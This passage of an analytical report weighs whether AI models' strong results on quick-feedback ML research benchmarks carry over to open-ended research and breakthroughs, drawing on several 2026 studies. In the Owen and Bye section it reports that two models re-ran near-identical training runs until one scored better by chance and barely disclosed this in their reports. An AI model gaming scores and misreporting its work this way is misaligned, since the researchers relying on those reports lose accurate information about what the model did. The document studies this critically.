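The multiplier compares two runs at the lower of their final scores. If a model finishes above the expert, its multiplier depends only on how soon it passed the expert's score. A model that finished 1% higher and one that finished ten times as high would get the same multiplier if they passed that score at the same time. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converting the results to the human scale, but going far beyond the best Opus 5.0 runs still doesn't raise the multiplier.

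A second measure, the performance multiplier, does count the final score. On its scale, a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert's result scores 1. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. This measure has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better result can take much more compute to reach. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold while the final score rose by 13%.

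Both measures also take geometric means, which give little weight to a single exceptional result. Suppose a model exactly matches the expert in 47 of its 48 runs. In the other run, it passes the expert's score halfway through and finishes with a score ten times the expert's. In a direct comparison with the expert, its compute multiplier would rise from 1 to about 1.01 and its performance multiplier from 1 to 1.12. Both measures are reasonable ways to assess how well a model usually does, but a laboratory that wanted breakthroughs would care most about that one run.

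In practice, the test included no such run. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A further check of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected experiments, found none either. Most of the better AI submissions combined known methods. Similarly, 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, and 8% changed the structure of a known method. No human or AI tried the kind of idea whose success would show that judgment carries over to inventions.

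Gains in other quick-feedback tasks are similar. TTT-Discover beat the best human programs on the TriMul kernel task. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the experts who set the task, who described TTT-Discover's strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, which makes some parts of judgment less important. For example, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping these repeats does little harm when scores are precise, but it could do much more in a field where most apparent breakthroughs are errors.

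### Tests without a running score

Researchers often have to decide what counts as progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how well the models would do against people under equal conditions.

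Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, went further and asked whether models could match a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced. Besides the usual numerical reward, SDPO uses written feedback, such as an error message, to give the model much more detailed guidance without a separate teacher.

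GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 processor-hours to develop a training method that would beat a strong baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their reports. Here the models had a score to optimize, so the lack of one can't explain why neither found a new idea that worked.

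*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no target score. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tables of data could detect that its data had changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

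The agents completed all the engineering and began with good ideas, which the reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Kirgis and colleagues found that this pattern left the agents with their weakest approach.

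An agent that drops a hypothesis after one small negative test will often reject correct ones. Suppose it has three correct hypotheses and gives each a test that would detect a real effect 30% of the time. It will reject all three in 34% of cases (0.7³). Fable 5.1 made a mistake of this kind in a later run of Owen and Bye's test. It apparently knew about SDPO from its training data and tried to implement it, but gave up after several negative experiments, although the method was known to work.

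The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also had access to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. If AI reviewers can recognize good research, they could provide quick feedback for training on open-ended questions. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

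The table shows these results next to the same models' TasteVal scores. The best expert would score 1 in both of the middle columns.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score | Result on a more open-ended test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 | 15% of the human method's gain (Owen and Bye) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | Papers rated 2 and 1 out of 6 (Kirgis and colleagues) |
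| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | Best score, mostly from memory of the human method (Owen and Bye) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | Abandoned the human method (Owen and Bye) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | None |

The most informative case is Opus 4.8, which matched the best experts' final scores on quick tasks but did badly on open-ended questions. This suggests that the skill doesn't carry over automatically, though the comparison has weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. No human team got six days, so it isn't clear how well a good researcher would have done. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the software is unlikely to be the main cause.

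GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did better than their predecessors on Owen and Bye's task, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data, so their scores aren't evidence that they could have invented SDPO. Even so, neither fully solved the task. There has therefore been no uncontaminated test of whether the models that beat the experts on efficiency can invent new methods.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's staff, including planning research projects, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also missed the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2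 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### The argument from AI mathematics

Mathematics offers a more hopeful precedent. Models have practiced on huge numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI systems have since solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. In mathematics, at least, skill built up on small problems can lead to very large successes.

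Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, uses progress of this kind to make predictions about AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. One piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

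The analogy with mathematics is weakest in how much work it takes to check an idea. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. About 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one proof, and a proof checker can identify it with little computation, however important the theorem is. If only a full-scale training run could reveal a new method's payoff, a laboratory with the same odds would need about 3,000 such runs for the same chance of success. Easy checking can compensate for poor judgment in mathematics, so successes there don't show how good the judgment behind each attempt was.

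Mathematicians had already chosen the famous problems, much as TasteVal's designers had chosen theirs. New concepts are harder to evaluate than proofs. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discuss how confirming the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. In another interview, Patel and the mathematician Terence Tao discuss selection bias in reports of AI discoveries. A list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the same systems failed to solve.

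In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a summary of their study with Kirgis, Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress where results are easy to verify, such as in making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that this progress will lead to broad self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

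Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the slowest part of research limits its overall speed. If AI made 80% of the work a hundred times faster and left the other 20% unchanged, research overall would be less than five times as fast. Anthropic described a similar division in June when it said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

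*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts part of the objection, agreeing that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

The two sides disagree about how far progress on verifiable tasks will extend, but whether a task is verifiable doesn't determine how large its payoff is. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be checked and would have an enormous payoff. Anyone with enough computing can measure training efficiency, and the Transformer greatly improved it. An open-ended question, on the other hand, may lead only to a modest paper, like most conference submissions. So AI may still find breakthroughs despite the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed, but its successes in mathematics don't show that it can find them where checking takes a lot of resources. For AI research, much depends on whether a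 small experiment can show that an idea will have a large payoff.

### Early signs of a large payoff

A gain that grows with scale is probably the most useful early sign of a breakthrough, since the Transformer's advantage grew this way. Suppose a laboratory tests two methods at three computing budgets, each ten times the last, and wants to know how they will perform at a budget 100,000 times larger than the biggest test.

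| Method | Smallest test | Middle test | Largest test | Forecast at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.9× | 5.7× |
| B | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |

Method B wins all three small tests, but if the trends continue, A will be nearly three times as good at full scale. A judge trained on the winner of each test would learn to prefer B, while one trained on how the gain changes with scale could learn to prefer A without any example of a full-scale breakthrough.

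The forecast is sensitive to measurement error. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of three gains makes the error in the forecast's logarithm about 4.3 times the error in each measurement. The 95% range for method A runs from about 3.8× to 8.6× if each gain has a standard error of 5%, and from about 1.2× to 26× if the standard error is 20%. Repeating the tests would narrow these ranges.

Measuring a trend more precisely doesn't help if the trend itself changes. A newer method's apparent advantage may also grow with model size only because the older method's settings suit larger models less well. Before trusting the trend, a laboratory would have to tune both methods at every size.

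Tests at several model sizes also take much more compute than TasteVal's experiments. OpenRSI, which is developing a benchmark for AI research agents, lists a pretraining task on models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters. One run takes 18,432 H100-hours, about 460 times the compute budget of a TasteVal run. Such tasks could give agents practice at noticing which gains grow with model size, although the largest model is small by leading laboratories' standards.

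A second possible sign is a gain much larger than a usually accurate model predicted. If the model's forecasts are normally within a few percent of the result, such a gain probably means either a bug or a real discovery. Repeating the experiment independently would catch many of the bugs. A third possible sign is a gain that doesn't shrink when the laboratory adds the method to a system that already has other improvements. Many small gains overlap with those improvements and shrink, so a method that keeps its full advantage may be doing something new.

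None of these signs proves that an idea is a breakthrough. Rewarding a proposer for the forecast at full scale would also reward it for errors in the small tests, which the forecast magnifies. It would be safer to use the signs to decide which ideas get a larger test, and to base the reward on that test's result.

### Training on small results and testing on large ones

Researchers could directly test whether judgment carries over by training a judge only on ideas with ordinary payoffs, then having it rank later ideas that include some large successes. If it ranked those successes near the top, it would have learned something about breakthroughs from ordinary results.

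Researchers could run a first version of this test now, using citations. Li and Jacobson's test set has 62,555 papers, so the most-cited 0.5% is about 313 papers. One judge could train on earlier papers with the most-cited 5% removed, and another on all the earlier papers. Each would then pick 5% of the test papers, and the researchers would count how many of the 313 it had found. Random picks would find about 16. If a judge found half, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a substantial difference between the two judges.

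An untrained language model should take the same test. If the judge trained on ordinary papers did nearly as well as the one trained on all of them, and much better than the untrained model, its skill would carry over. If it got better at ranking ordinary papers but found fewer of the 313 than the untrained model did, training on ordinary papers would have steered it away from the most important ideas.

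The same test is much harder to run when the outcome is measured savings in computing. If one bold idea in 200 succeeds, a laboratory would need about 10,000 large-scale tests to collect 50 breakthroughs. A less demanding version would train the judge on gains at one scale and score it on gains at a scale 100 times larger, with a separate score for the ideas whose gains grew the most. The step from a laboratory experiment to a full training run is far larger than 100-fold, but a judge that failed at a 100-fold increase would probably fail at a greater one.
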